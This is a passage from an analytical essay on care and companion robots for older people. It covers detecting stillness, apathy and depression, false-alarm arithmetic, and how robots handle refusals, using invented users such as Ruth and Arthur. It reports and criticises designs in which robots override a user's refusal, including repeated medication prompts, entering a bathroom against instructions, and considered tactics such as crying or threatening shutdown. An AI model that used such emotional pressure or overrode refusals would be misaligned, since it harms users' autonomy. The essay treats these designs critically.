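
Evidence about solitude also needs careful reading, because being alone is not the same as being lonely. *Towards Healthy Aging through Semantic Enrichment* cites estimates that older adults spend about 70% of their time alone, compared with 35% for younger and middle-aged adults. Bennett describes a British study of about 4,500 people who were either socially isolated or lonely, of whom only about 9% were both. Someone therefore has to ask Ruth whether she is lonely, because a sensor can only count her visitors.

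Isolation, like loneliness, is associated with poor health. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of 90 cohort studies of social isolation, loneliness and mortality* (Wang et al., 2023) found 32% higher mortality among isolated people and 14% higher among lonely ones. Illness could again explain some of this, since ill people go out less. An isolated person also has nobody to notice when something is wrong, which is a reason to give the contented Ruth a reliable way to call for help rather than more conversation.

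Choice seems to affect how solitude feels. In *Balance between solitude and socializing* (Weinstein et al., 2023), 178 adults aged 35 and over kept a diary for three weeks. On days with more time alone, they felt lonelier and less satisfied, but also less stressed and freer to be themselves. The loneliness and dissatisfaction shrank or disappeared when they had chosen to be alone. So a system would need to know both how long Ruth's quiet afternoon lasted and whether she chose it.

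### How monitors recognise unusual stillness

Many home monitors learn what is normal for one person and flag departures from it. *A Personalised Formal Verification Framework for Monitoring Activities of Daily Living* (2025) describes one that combines sensor data with interviews and the layout of the home. Software models the home from the sensors' positions, and the researchers add by hand what to expect of the resident. An interview could establish that Ruth listens to the radio from two until five, so the monitor would not have to treat her stillness during those hours as unexplained.

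A simpler monitor might use only the length of her quiet spells. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that they average 150 minutes, with a standard deviation of 20, and that the monitor sends an alert when a spell runs more than two standard deviations above the average, which is 190 minutes. If the lengths follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of ordinary afternoons will trigger an alert, or roughly eight a year.

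If Ruth's hip was already hurting when her daughter installed the monitor, its baseline would include the painful afternoons, and it would flag her recovery as a departure from routine. Dementia creates a different problem. *RARR* (2025) notes that cognitive impairment makes a person's routine more variable. If the standard deviation doubled to 40 minutes, the monitor above would not alert anyone until 230 minutes.

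Changes in routine can still be informative. The review *Clinical Outcomes of Passive Sensors in Remote Monitoring* describes a study in which people with mild cognitive impairment used the bathroom and kitchen more than others. But a daughter can't work out from a difference between groups why her parent was inactive for one long afternoon.

Falls are easier to define, and some detectors make few false alarms. *TaFall* (2026) describes a heat sensor that ran for 27 days in three bedrooms and a living room in two care facilities, with a false-alarm rate of 0.00126%. According to the paper, the rate has to be so low because a system that runs continuously makes so many decisions that a 2% error rate could mean dozens of needless alerts a day. The false alarms had five kinds of cause, including hot objects left in the room, so there must have been at least five. This is a good result for falls,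 but a fall detector can't identify a sore hip or a low mood.

Laboratory results can also mislead. *An Event-triggered System for Social Persuasion and Danger Alert* (2025) describes a monitor for older people's homes, but the 20 people who tried it were aged 17 to 62. Lighting and camera position distorted its event counts.

### A robot dog that asks "Are you okay?"

Meng, Sandoval and colleagues (2026), in *From Companion to Guardian*, publish the full rules by which a companion robot decides that stillness may be an emergency. A camera looks for a sudden drop of the body, lying down, or closed eyes, and a microphone listens for phrases such as "I fell" or "I feel dizzy". The software counts each sign as 1 if it is present and 0 if it isn't, and adds them up, with a maximum score of 1:

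score = (0.55 × fall) + (0.35 × lying) + (0.25 × eyes closed) + (0.50 × distress phrase)

If the score is 0.5 or more, the robot stops, raises its body slightly, turns its light yellow and asks "Are you okay?" It waits 60 seconds for an answer, or 40 if the score is at least 0.7 and 20 if it is at least 0.9. If no answer comes, it sounds an alarm and sends alerts. A separate rule starts the same check, with the 60-second limit, when the person has been lying down or has had her eyes closed for five seconds, even though neither sign alone raises the score to 0.5.

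So if Ruth shuts her eyes to listen to music, she has to answer the robot's question within about a minute. Once she has said "okay", the robot ignores her closed eyes until she opens them, so it asks only once during a continuous rest. If she glances at the clock and shuts them again, it can ask again. If she has dozed off and doesn't hear the question, it raises the alarm.

When Ruth has a sore hip but sits upright and silent with her eyes open, her score is 0. The robot therefore misses her pain, although it disturbs her when she is asleep. This isn't a failure by the robot's own standard, because Meng and colleagues designed it for emergencies. But a family might assume that a robot that asks whether their mother is okay can tell if she isn't.

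The published tests checked whether the software followed its rules, not how accurately it sensed what was happening. In 105 automated trials, the researchers fed signs directly into the software, and in 25 more, one researcher acted out falls, lying down and closing their eyes. The software followed its rules every time. Meng and colleagues set the score's weights by hand and warn that the score is not a probability of an emergency. They have not yet measured false alarms during ordinary activities such as resting on a sofa.

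### Apathy and depression

Clinicians define apathy as a change from how a person was before. Under criteria that Philippe Robert and colleagues published in 2018, her goal-directed activity must have fallen below its previous level for at least four weeks, most of the time, in at least two of three areas: behaviour and thinking, emotion, and social interaction. The change must also impair her daily life, and physical disability, drugs or a major change in her surroundings must not fully explain it. A woman who has always spent her afternoons by the radio does not meet this definition. If a sore hip keeps someone indoors, there is reason to look for an explanation other than apathy.

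Under the American Psychiatric Association's manual, a diagnosis of major depression requires at least five of nine symptoms over the same two weeks, including either low mood or a loss of interest or pleasure. The other symptoms include poor sleep, tiredness, guilt and thoughts of death. Loss of interest also occurs in apathy, but it typically distresses a depressed person, whereas someone with apathy may not mind it. Apathy also tends to be stable, while depression may come and go, according to *Revisiting Apathy in Alzheimer's Disease*.

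Both are common in dementia. Leung, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of depression, anxiety, and apathy symptoms across dementia stages*, pooled 20 studies of 5,897 people:

| Stage of dementia | Apathy (95% confidence interval) | Depression (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 54% (45–62%) | 38% (32–45%) |
| Moderate | 59% (44–73%) | 41% (33–49%) |
| Severe | 43% (10–75%) | 37% (17–56%) |

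The differences between stages are too uncertain to show any trend. Estimates also depend on where and how researchers measure apathy. *Revisiting Apathy in Alzheimer's Disease* gives a prevalence of about 50% in clinics and 35% in the community. Yu, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *The prevalence of apathy in Lewy body dementia*, found an average of 57% in dementia with Lewy bodies, but individual studies ranged from 29% to 100%. Some researchers counted any sign of apathy on a standard questionnaire, while others required a score of at least 4. A developer who trains a detector on such data also adopts the threshold the researchers chose.

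Apathy and depression often occur together. *Apathy, depression, and dementia risk in older adults* followed 12,646 people without dementia. Of those with depression, 57% also had apathy, compared with 19% of those without depression. So a system that found apathy in Ruth would still need to check whether she also had a treatable depression.

Motion sensors give some indication of symptoms such as agitation, wandering and apathy in people with dementia. In *Can accelerometry identify/monitor neuropsychiatric symptoms correlated with motor activity*, Guseva, Iaboni and colleagues (2025) reviewed studies that compared sensor readings with these symptoms and found a pooled correlation of 0.61, or 0.55 without the studies of wandering. At 0.55, movement accounts for about 30% of the variation in symptoms. Only four of the twelve datasets concerned apathy, and the pooled figure doesn't measure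 how many people with apathy a sensor would miss.

Chosen rest looks the same as apathy or pain in movement data. *Digital health technologies in frontotemporal dementia* (2026) reports that people with apathy move less and stay still for longer. So do people with painful hips and people who choose to sit and listen to the radio. The review also notes that wrist sensors overestimated sleep in one kind of frontotemporal dementia, so even their distinction between dozing and lying awake is unreliable.

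Speech can also help identify apathy. König and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting apathy in older adults with cognitive disorders using automatic speech analysis*, recorded 60 patients telling a happy story and an unhappy one. Given one patient with apathy and one without, their software would correctly identify the one with apathy about 88% of the time if both were men and 77% if both were women. But these patients had agreed to tell stories, and Ruth's "no, thank you" provides much less speech to analyse.

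Asking people directly detects depression fairly well. Tsoi and colleagues (2017) pooled studies of older adults who answered two questions, one about feeling down or hopeless and one about having little interest or pleasure in doing things. The questions identified about 92% of those with depression and correctly cleared about 68% of those without it. They are useful if a nurse follows up the positive answers, but they would be a bad basis for automatic action because they wrongly flag nearly a third of people without depression. Someone with apathy could also answer yes to the second question.

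A robot might learn more from what Ruth does when her radio loses its signal. If she gets it back or calls for help, she is still pursuing a goal. If she keeps sitting in silence, something may have changed, although she may just be asleep. This is a small test of the motivation that apathy removes, and it doesn't require her to go for a walk.

### Fifty-nine alarms

Even an accurate detector's alarms will mostly be false if problems are rare. Suppose there is a hidden problem on 10 of 1,000 quiet afternoons. A detector with 90% sensitivity would catch 9 of the 10 problems. If it also has 95% specificity, meaning that it stays silent on 95% of the afternoons without a problem, it would raise about 50 false alarms.

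| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden problem | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| No problem | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |
| Total | 58.5 | 941.5 | 1,000 |

Of about 59 alarms, 9 (15%) are real, so a system that acts on every alarm will needlessly disturb someone more than five times for each problem it finds. The detector would need a specificity of about 99.1% to make half its alarms real without missing more problems.

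Meng and colleagues cite evidence that false alarms make people trust later alarms less. After a few dozen false alarms, Ruth's daughter may not answer the phone when Ruth needs help. Ruth may also start fidgeting or getting up just to keep the machine quiet, and an activity log would record that as an improvement.

The proportion of correct alarms depends heavily on the group. If the same detector were used to screen 1,000 people with mild dementia for apathy, and 540 had it, as in Leung and colleagues' estimate, it would raise 486 true alarms and 23 false ones, so about 95% of its alarms would be correct. Even a correct alarm would not settle what to do, because a person with apathy can be comfortable where she is.

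Waiting for a second alarm helps with problems that last. Suppose each of the 1,000 cases is now a pair of successive afternoons, and the system acts only if it raises an alarm on both. If its errors on the two days were independent, it would catch about 8 of the 10 problems and act needlessly in only two or three cases. The real gain would be smaller, because the errors won't be independent. If Ruth's habit of closing her eyes sets off a false alarm on a contented Monday, it will probably do so again on Tuesday.

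### Waiting, asking or sending someone

After an alarm, the system can wait, ask Ruth one question, or ask a person to look in. Suppose that 6 of the 9 people with a detected problem would admit it when asked, that 2 of the 50 without one would also report something, and that a visitor always recognises a problem. The three responses compare as follows, with figures rounded.

| Response to each alarm | People disturbed needlessly | Visits | Problems found | Problems missed |
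|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Ask, and send someone only if she reports a problem | 50 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Send someone every time | 50 | 59 | 9 | 1 |

Asking one question avoids 51 visits but misses three more problems. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the problems are. After a fall, help is urgent because a long time on the floor raises the risk of complications and death, and a person who can't answer needs help most. In that case it makes sense to ask first and send someone if there is no answer, as Meng and colleagues do. This makes less sense for a woman who dozes in her chair every day after lunch. They suggest considering the time of day and whether the person is on a bed or sofa, which would make her silence less alarming.

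A good way to check for the sore hip is to ask Ruth a specific question, "Does anything hurt when you stand up?" It takes a few seconds and, unlike "Would you like a walk?", gives her an opening to mention pain. If she hides the pain from the robot, a visitor may still see her wince while walking to the kettle.

Depression and apathy rarely need a response the same afternoon, so the system can watch for a change over days and then involve someone who knows the user. Both are still worth detecting. In *Apathy as a Predictor for Conversion From Mild Cognitive Impairment to Dementia*, people with mild cognitive impairment and apathy developed dementia at about 1.5 times the rate of those without apathy. This link is a reason to arrange an assessment, but it doesn't show that more afternoon activity would prevent dementia.

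Human attention is the most informative response, but also the hardest to supply. *How can robots facilitate physical, cognitive, and social engagement*, by Preston, Shippy and Aldwin, describes American nursing facilities where staff already have more work than they can sustain. Care assistants there also check each resident's mood and ask whether she wants to join in activities, so a system in such a home could add a note for the next round instead of calling someone. If Ruth lives alone and has agreed to share the information, the system could tell her daughter before the usual Sunday visit that the week had been quieter than normal, and the daughter could then find out why.

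## What the system does when the user says no or wants quiet

Once a system has ruled out an emergency, it may still suggest a walk, a tablet or a phone call. If Ruth says "no, thank you", it can drop the subject, try again or tell somebody. Researchers have asked residents, carers and relatives what a robot should do after a refusal. Most respondents think the older person should decide, but they disagree about how much the robot may try to persuade the person first.

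### Refusing therapy in a Swiss nursing home

In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, Zhong and Schmiedel (2025) asked people at one nursing home about a robot that would fetch residents for therapy. The robot would find the resident, remind her of the appointment, chat with her on the walk to the therapy room, and hand her over. They interviewed five residents, eight carers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. Interviewees described what mattered to them at each stage, then chose the three most important values from 14 cards. They also ran two focus groups, one with staff and a bystander, and one in which three residents watched a real robot demonstrate possible interactions.

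All five groups said that the resident makes the final decision about whether to refuse therapy. Four of the groups also wanted the robot to try to motivate her before accepting her refusal. The residents did not ask for this, but there were only five of them, too few to conclude much from. One therapist said that staff always try at least twice. They have to judge whether a resident is still deciding, and might respond to another two sentences, or has made up her mind. The therapist doubted that a robot could do this.

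Zhong and Schmiedel argue that this tension between autonomy and care resolves itself, because everyone puts autonomy first. But agreeing that the resident has the final say doesn't settle when the persuasion has to stop. Therapists also wanted the robot to notify them of refusals so that staff could step in. A resident who had turned the robot down twice might then have to turn down a carer as well. The visit could be useful if she had refused because she felt dizzy. Still, Zhong and Schmiedel recommend that the robot ask for consent before telling staff that a resident feels unwell, but set no such condition for reporting a refusal.

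The groups also understood respect differently. Residents associated it with being able to assert their rights, while two relatives wanted the robot to politely show some authority because residents might not follow it otherwise.

Calmness mattered to every group, which Zhong and Schmiedel had not expected. Carers wanted the robot to respond slowly and do one thing at a time. Most residents stressed that it should notice whether they felt like talking. One resident did not want to deal with the robot every day, which the researchers interpret as a possible need for solitude.

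### How far older people would let a robot push

The ACCOMPANY focus groups that discussed Marie's leg ulcers and Louis's poker also discussed how hard a robot may push its user. In *What asking potential users about ethical values adds to our understanding*, Draper, Sorell and colleagues report on the nine groups of older people, which had 55 participants in total. One French participant said that if older people say no, "it should be no". Many others agreed that the robot should normally follow the user's wishes, but they wanted it to call for help after a serious fall.

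Yet many participants were willing to put some pressure on Frank, an invented man whose daughter wants him to join an online fishing forum. A Dutch participant thought he should try it a couple of times, and that someone should change the robot's program back if he still disliked it. A French participant suggested pretending to press the wrong button so that Frank would come across the forum seemingly by chance. That goes further than persistence, because Frank can't refuse the forum if nobody openly offers it.

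The Dutch groups also suggested letting the user postpone the walk, which would suit Ruth better. The user could tell the robot that she wants to watch a programme now and will walk in an hour and a half. A system that recognises only "yes" and "no" would record this as a refusal, although she has agreed to the walk and objected only to the time.

Some participants thought that anyone who accepts a robot at home has agreed to cooperate with it. Draper and colleagues reply that under the norms of healthcare ethics a person can withdraw her consent, so neither the robot nor anyone else may compel her. They add that the provider could then reasonably take the robot away, even if she likes other things about it. The prospect of losing the robot could discourage people from refusing honestly. If Ruth enjoyed its company in the evening, she might accept walks she didn't want in order to keep it.

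People who live alone also differ in how much conversation they want from a robot. Coghlan, Waycott and colleagues (2021), in *Dignity, Autonomy, and Style of Company*, interviewed 16 Australians aged 65 or over about the human company they liked, then showed them short videos of a robot dog, a toy-like vehicle and ElliQ. ElliQ speaks first, which appealed to several lonely participants. Beth, 80, said it would break the silence of the day. Gwen, 89, a lifelong loner, disliked the same feature. Lisa called it nagging, and Brianne said she might take an axe to a robot that kept interrupting and telling her what to do.

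Even people who wanted company wanted to control it. Sarah liked ElliQ and said she would buy something like it, but she worried about losing control to it. Calvin, who described himself as very lonely, liked the idea of a robot dog that he could switch on only when he wanted it. A designer therefore couldn't tell from a loneliness score whether the user or the system should start the conversation.

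Coghlan and colleagues suggest a less talkative robot for people who prefer solitude, and medication reminders only when someone has forgotten a dose. Their participants were reacting to enthusiastic videos of about a minute each, so some might come to like the robots more or less after living with one. For example, an interruption that seems charming on video may become less so with repetition.

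### Filming and refused medication

A refusal matters more when it concerns medicine, because a missed dose can be harmful. *A Care Robot with Ethical Sensing System for Older Adults at Home* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2022) reports how 22 carers and 25 nurses and other medical workers responded to two dilemmas. In one, Mr A has nearly fallen twice and lets a robot monitor him in the bathroom, but not while he undresses. In the other, Mr K ignores his lunchtime medicine because it makes him very sleepy, and the robot hovers around him and keeps telling him to take it. The table gives their average answers on a scale from 1 (a firm no) to 7 (a firm yes).

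| Question | Carers | Medical staff |
|---|---|---|
| Should the robot stop filming immediately when the user asks? | 3.82 | 5.28 |
| Should it stop prompting immediately when he refuses his medicine? | 3.09 | 3.20 |
| Should it stop if he still refuses after about three instructions? | 4.82 | 4.80 |
| Should it require him to take the medicine until he completes the dose? | 4.77 | 4.32 |

The medical staff were clearly more willing than the other group to stop the camera. The two groups agreed about medicine, but their answers are hard to reconcile because, on average, both slightly favoured giving up after three attempts and also slightly favoured continuing until he had taken the full dose. These answers are weak support for treating three attempts as the right number.

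Kim and colleagues nevertheless used it in Dori, their teddy-bear robot, which stops recommending medicine after three prompts and sends a record to the user's family and medical staff. If the user tells Dori to turn off its camera, it first explains why it is filming, then stops filming at the second "no". During some care tasks it may ask for confirmation up to three times. It can also detect movement from the positions of a person's joints without storing any pictures. This protects Mr A from embarrassing recordings, but it doesn't meet his request not to be monitored while undressing.

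The researchers adopted the carers' judgments because Dori would take over part of the carers' work. They asked no older people and assumed that users share their families' goals. But Mr K refuses his medicine because it makes him sleepy, which his family may not know. A doctor might be able to change the dose or the time of day, but a record of three refused prompts would not include his reason. A robot that asked him why, and passed on the answer if he agreed, would do more for his health than one that repeated the instruction.

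### Weighing a refusal against wellbeing

Dori mostly counts refusals, but a robot can also weigh them against other concerns, as the robot with seven duties does. An ethical governor is a layer of software that checks a robot's possible actions before it chooses one. *Implementing Pro-social Rule Bending in an Elder-care Robot Environment* (Ramanayake and Nallur, 2023) describes a governor that can break a rule for someone's benefit. The simulated robot follows a resident around her home and records her activities to help identify cognitive problems. She tells it not to follow her into the bathroom, then stays there longer than usual. The robot can wait outside, go in, or go to its charging station.

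The governor scores each option on autonomy, wellbeing and availability, which depends on the battery. Obeying the resident scores 1 for autonomy and disobeying scores −0.7. Waiting outside scores lower for wellbeing the longer she is out of sight, but going in to look for her always scores 0.7. If a robot added the autonomy and wellbeing scores, going in would total 0, and waiting would total more than that until its wellbeing score had fallen almost to the minimum of −1. This helps explain why the simulated robot that adds up scores waits so long before going in.

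The governor therefore also uses a collection of cases with expert opinions, from which it retrieves the three most similar to the present one, and a set of weights from 1 to 10. Ramanayake and Nallur set the weights at 9 for wellbeing and 3 each for autonomy and availability. The governor favours breaking a rule only when the expert opinion and the weights both support doing so.

In the simulation, the resident's bathroom visits last 10 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and the governed robot goes in after about 15. If she never comes out, this could save her life, whereas a robot that strictly obeyed her would wait outside indefinitely. But if she is fine and takes 20 minutes, the governed robot walks in on her needlessly. Ramanayake and Nallur acknowledge that the other robots do better in that case. If visit lengths followed a bell curve, about 16% would exceed 15 minutes,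 so someone who used the bathroom six times a day could expect roughly one needless intrusion a day.

The dilemma is hard partly because the robot can do so little. It can't knock or ask through the door whether she is all right. In the Swiss nursing home, one resident was happy for a robot to knock and enter, while another insisted that it ask permission. If the bathroom robot could knock, it could leave a slow but healthy woman alone and go in only if she didn't answer.

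The weights could matter even more at home. Suppose Ruth tells such a robot to leave her alone until five. If wellbeing counts three times as much as autonomy, and the expert cases treat long periods of sitting as harmful, the governor could let the robot interrupt her every afternoon. Whoever sets up the robot chooses the weights, and that may not be Ruth.

### Limits on emotional pressure

The system shouldn't consider some kinds of pressure at all. In *Robot Assistance in Medication Management Tasks*, Wilson describes a robot, SAM, whose user, Patty, is distressed and doesn't want to take her medicine. If Patty has become attached to SAM, the robot could cry or threaten to shut down unless she takes the medicine, much as some companion apps plead with users who say goodbye. SAM could also administer the medicine against her will, which Wilson notes could amount to battery. Its gentler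 options are to reason with her, or to express concern and listen.

In the proposed design, a fixed constraint rules out emotional manipulation before SAM compares the remaining actions by expected utility. Harm counts for more when it is the means to a goal than when it is a side effect, and a model of empathy also adjusts the values. Expressing concern may then score higher than reasoning with Patty. It probably won't get Patty to take the tablet on time, but it could build trust that helps later.

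A fixed constraint against crying makes sense because crying might well work. Without one, a system that weighed only costs and benefits would cry whenever the medicine was important enough. But the design is a proposal, and Wilson had so far compared the empathy model only with people's judgments about runaway trolleys. Listening can also be unwelcome if Patty wants to be alone, because a robot that encourages her to talk about her worries is making another demand on her.

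### Doing nothing as an option

A null action is an option to do nothing and leave the person in peace. Phone apps that decide whether to send a message have one by design, but whether they use it depends on their reward. *Modeling Mobile Health Users as Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) describes an app that encourages people to do physical therapy and gives its reward as:

reward = 2 × (1 if the user exercises, otherwise 0) − 1

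The app gains a point when the user exercises and loses one when she doesn't. It therefore loses a point on a day when she deliberately rests, or when an urgent phone call prevents the exercise she had planned. The formula subtracts nothing for interrupting her, so the app has no reason to stay silent if a message has even a small chance of working and doesn't reduce later exercise.

*Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2022) describes a penalty for sending messages in Oralytics, an app that encourages people to look after their teeth. Too many messages, or badly timed ones, can annoy users until they stop responding. A learning method that considers only the immediate reward would miss this because the damage comes later. The designers therefore subtract the penalty from the reward as a rough substitute for estimating a message's effect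 on future rewards. *Personalized HeartSteps* identifies the same problem in activity coaching.

The penalty for sending messages gives the app a limited reason to stay quiet. The designers train the algorithm with this penalty but judge the results by the original reward, which doesn't include it. Under that reward, a message that irritates a user matters only if she later takes worse care of her teeth. But Ruth is worse off as soon as she loses an hour of quiet, even if she is still willing to respond to the next message.

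### A prompting rule and its limits

A rule for Ruth's robot could count that cost directly. The following one is illustrative, with invented numbers:

prompt only if chance of acceptance × benefit > cost of interrupting

Suppose Ruth accepts one suggested walk in ten, and an interruption counts as a loss of 1. If the designer values a walk at 5, the expected benefit is 0.5 and the robot stays silent; at 20, the expected benefit is 2 and the robot prompts her. The decision changes at a value of 10, so it depends on the designer's view of what is good for Ruth, as it did with the weights on comfort and activity.

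At a benefit of 20, the rule also prompts her every time it runs, because a refusal doesn't change any of the three numbers. If it runs every 20 minutes from two o'clock until just before five, she gets nine prompts. If each had an independent 10% chance of success, she would accept at least one on about 61% of afternoons. The robot's log would record a successful walk even if she had agreed only to stop the questions. Some people in the ACCOMPANY groups worried about this with a machine that never gets tired.

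Remembering a refusal helps because it lowers the estimated chance of acceptance. Suppose each refusal halves that chance for the rest of the day. After one refusal, the left side is 0.05 × 20 = 1, which no longer exceeds the cost, so the robot goes quiet. But remembering refusals isn't enough on its own if the designer sets the benefit very high. With a benefit of 100, the robot would prompt her four times before the left side fell below 1.

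A cap on repeated offers applies regardless of the benefit. The Swiss therapist's two attempts and Dori's three prompts are possible starting points for the limit, but both concern treatments due at a particular time. A walk can usually wait until tomorrow, so one offer a day seems enough, with a second if Ruth says "later". Urgent help after a fall needs a separate rule.

Ruth would also need a quiet mode, because a cap on each activity doesn't limit the total number of interruptions. If the robot may suggest a walk, a quiz, a phone call, a drink and some stretches twice each, it can still interrupt her ten times in an afternoon. In quiet mode it would make no suggestions or small talk and would stop following her around. It would still respond to a fall and give any medication reminders she had asked to keep. She should be able to turn quiet mode on without giving a reason, and choose when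 it ends so she doesn't silence the robot for months by accident.

The three measures affect the four Ruths differently.

| Ruth | Cap on repeats | Remembered "no" | Quiet mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Content | Limits the interruptions if the designer overrates walks | Makes offers rarer if she keeps declining | Gives her an uninterrupted programme |
| (b) In pain | Spares her from refusing again and again | Could hide the hip problem if the robot stores only "dislikes walks" | Lets her rest, but may delay help for her hip |
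| (c) Depressed | Prevents prompts from becoming a daily reproach | Could end offers she would welcome after recovering | Gives her relief, but heavy use may be a sign of withdrawal |
| (d) With dementia | Limits interruptions that may each seem new to her | Keeps a refusal in force after she has forgotten it | May be no use unless someone else can turn it on |

The measures work with almost no drawbacks when Ruth is content. If the robot tries again when she is in pain, it should ask about pain rather than repeat the offer. It should store her answer with the refusal so that it can offer the walk again if her hip improves.

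If the user is depressed, the robot should treat her "no" as lasting only a few days. It might then suggest something smaller, such as opening the window. If she uses quiet mode all day for several weeks, that could be worth mentioning to her doctor, but only under an arrangement she has accepted. Otherwise she may stop using quiet mode to avoid being reported.

Dementia makes a refusal harder to recognise. *What helps, what hinders?* reports on focus groups about a robot for group therapy with people who have dementia. Participants raised voluntariness and the respectful handling of refusals. Ruth may push the robot away or turn back to the radio without saying anything, and the robot should treat either as a "no". Her carers could also schedule quiet hours around her usual programmes. The schedule should restrict only the robot, so that someone can still take her out if she puts her coat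 on at three o'clock.

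## Preference-based and objective-list systems compared on the same users

Quiet hours and caps on repeated offers limit what a robot does but don't change its objective. To compare objectives, imagine five robots, each with a different objective, taking turns in Ruth's living room. Each arrives at three o'clock, when the radio is on. Ruth has been in her chair since lunch and has already turned down a walk.

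One robot uses the reminiscence robot's reward, which is based on Ruth's responses and mood. Another, a simplified companion product, tries to maximise the minutes she spends with it. A third follows the Andersons' seven duties. A fourth tries to raise her score on ICECAP-O, the capability questionnaire that a nurse goes through with her every month. The last has estimated her preferences from her past refusals and doesn't ask her any questions.

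### What each robot does next

| Objective | (a) Content | (b) In pain | (c) Depressed | (d) With dementia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses and mood | Keeps asking easy questions | Comforts her and may change the topic | Comforts her, or asks easy questions if she only seems flat | Asks, explains or comforts, depending on how it reads her |
| Time of use | Starts a chat and tries to prolong it | The same | The same | The same |
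| Seven duties | Goes over to get her talking and moving | The same | The same | The same |
| Quality-of-life scale | Waits for the programme to end, then offers to help arrange who would come if she fell | Asks what she can no longer manage | Offers help with something she used to value, or asks whether a nurse may call | Follows her daughter's answers, because Ruth can't complete the questionnaire |
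| Learned preferences | Leaves her alone | Leaves her alone | Leaves her alone | Leaves her alone |

The next table shows which robots would leave each Ruth better off than an afternoon with no robot. It uses the simplest preference-based account, which counts what she wants now, and an objective list of health, friendship, enjoyment and control. The entries are judgements, and a different list would change some of them.

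| | Hedonism | What she wants now | Objective list |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Content | The scale, if she worries less afterwards | The scale, if she welcomes the offer | The scale, and perhaps the duties if they get her walking |
| (b) In pain | The scale, if it leads to treatment, and the mood reward a little | The scale, because she would like to go out | The scale |
| (c) Depressed | The scale, and any robot whose company lifts her mood | None, if she wants to be left alone | The scale, and perhaps the duties |
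| (d) With dementia | None, while she is enjoying the radio | None | Perhaps the duties, and the scale if her daughter has asked for more company |

The robot that learned from refusals is not in the second table because it does nothing for anyone. It also does no harm, which is an advantage when Ruth is content.

The questionnaire robot does best, mainly because a nurse has asked questions that the four women would answer differently. A preference-based robot could ask questions too, and if it asked Ruth whether anything hurt when she stood up, it would be as likely to find her sore hip. ICECAP-O is partly preference-based, since it asks whether she can have the friendship she wants. In practice, whether a robot watches Ruth or asks her questions may matter as much as whether it uses preferences or an objective list.

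All three accounts favour treating the hip, and none supports keeping a contented woman talking just to increase the time she spends using the system. They disagree about the depressed Ruth, who wants to be left alone but would probably be better off if somebody came, and about whether someone who would rather listen to the radio should go for a walk.

### Pestering the content or abandoning the unwell

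A robot with a list of goods tends to pester contented people, because it can nearly always find something on the list that they lack. Since illness changes what people choose, a robot that learns from choices tends to abandon them when they are unwell.

Suppose that three of ten women are unwell, and that the duty robot visits all ten while the preference robot visits none. Suppose also that a needless interruption scores 1 error point, that leaving an unwell woman without help scores 5, and, generously to the duty robot, that every visit to an unwell woman helps. The duty robot then scores 7 and the preference robot 15. If only one of the ten is unwell, the scores are 9 and 5. The scores are equal when one woman in six is unwell, so the duty robot could do better in a ward for people just out of hospital and the preference robot could do better in a block of retirement flats.

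Of the two errors, pestering is also easier to detect. A woman whom a robot pesters can complain, mute it or send it back. If the robot abandons her by honouring every refusal, she has nothing to complain about and her log looks like a satisfied user's. A company that improves its product by reading complaints will therefore correct the pestering but may never learn of the abandonment.

### A man who prefers the robot

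Arthur, also invented, is 81, clear-headed and in fair health. He talks to his robot for three hours a day and knows it is a machine. Visitors tire him, and he has asked his niece to stop coming on Sundays because she tidies his papers and then wants him to say he is all right.

Arthur's life satisfies all five objectives. He gives relevant answers in a good mood, and he uses the robot for hours, so the duty to minimise non-interaction is already met. On the questionnaire he can truthfully say that he has all the love and friendship he wants, which earns the top score for attachment. The robot that learns his preferences might even help him put his niece off. ElliQ, whose code of ethics includes a commitment to human company, would at least keep suggesting that he ring someone.

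Arthur is doing well on a hedonist account. He is also doing well on a preference-based account, unless the robot produced his preference, as the relationship-seeking chatbots in Kirk and colleagues' trial seem to have done. Someone who still thinks his life is missing something needs an argument that doesn't depend on his enjoyment or his wishes.

### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow offers one. His fully automated nursing home has cheerful residents, and he grants that they may even be happier than they would be with rushed and sometimes curt human staff. The argument that they are still badly off runs roughly as follows:

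1. Recognition and respect are good for a person, whether or not she notices them.
2. Both consist in relationships with beings who can value her and who are vulnerable themselves.
3. Robots have no inner life, so they can't enter into such relationships.
4. A person whom only robots care for therefore lacks two important goods, however contented she is.

Sparrow distinguishes recognition, which concerns the form of a relationship, from respect, which concerns its content. Citizens get recognition when officials treat them courteously, and respect when they are given a vote. An insult attacks recognition, while an assault attacks respect.

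Sparrow openly introduces the objective list at step 1. His reasons are the morphine case, adaptive preferences, and the possibility that a person might want nothing from life except a large collection of bottle tops. He also thinks that counting only informed desires tends to reintroduce the list.

A preference-based account can support part of Sparrow's conclusion without the list. Some residents want somebody to value them and wrongly believe that the robot does. They aren't getting what they want, even if they are cheerful. Sparrow suspects that only people under such an illusion would be happy in his nursing home. But Arthur is under no illusion and doesn't want his niece's attention, so in his case the argument depends entirely on step 1.

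Sparrow accepts that people like Arthur may reasonably prefer a robot for bathing and dressing, because a human helper embarrasses them or because the robot lets them stay in their own home. He adds that living a life one has chosen probably belongs on the objective list. If other people honour Arthur's choice, they show him respect, and he may be willing to accept the loss of recognition.

Even so, Sparrow gives three reasons for giving such choices little weight. People can choose what leaves them worse off, even after counting the value of choosing. Their choices also depend on the options they have, and a society that spends on robots instead of carers' wages may leave them to choose between a machine and nobody. Finally, designers decide which activities a robot supports, so well-placed engineers and companies shape the lives of isolated old people who had little say in the design.

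The second reason is economic. Care providers will adopt robots when a robot costs less than a worker, and Sparrow thinks it naive to expect them to spend the savings on more human contact. He quotes an Australian industry paper's co-author, who hoped that technology could cut the number of staff needed by perhaps 5%.

This part of the argument is persuasive, and it doesn't need an objective list. On a preference-based account, it is also a loss when residents would rather have a person and can't get one. But the argument is about what societies should build and pay for. It does little to show that Arthur is badly off, because his niece would come next Sunday if he asked her.

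### Replies to Sparrow

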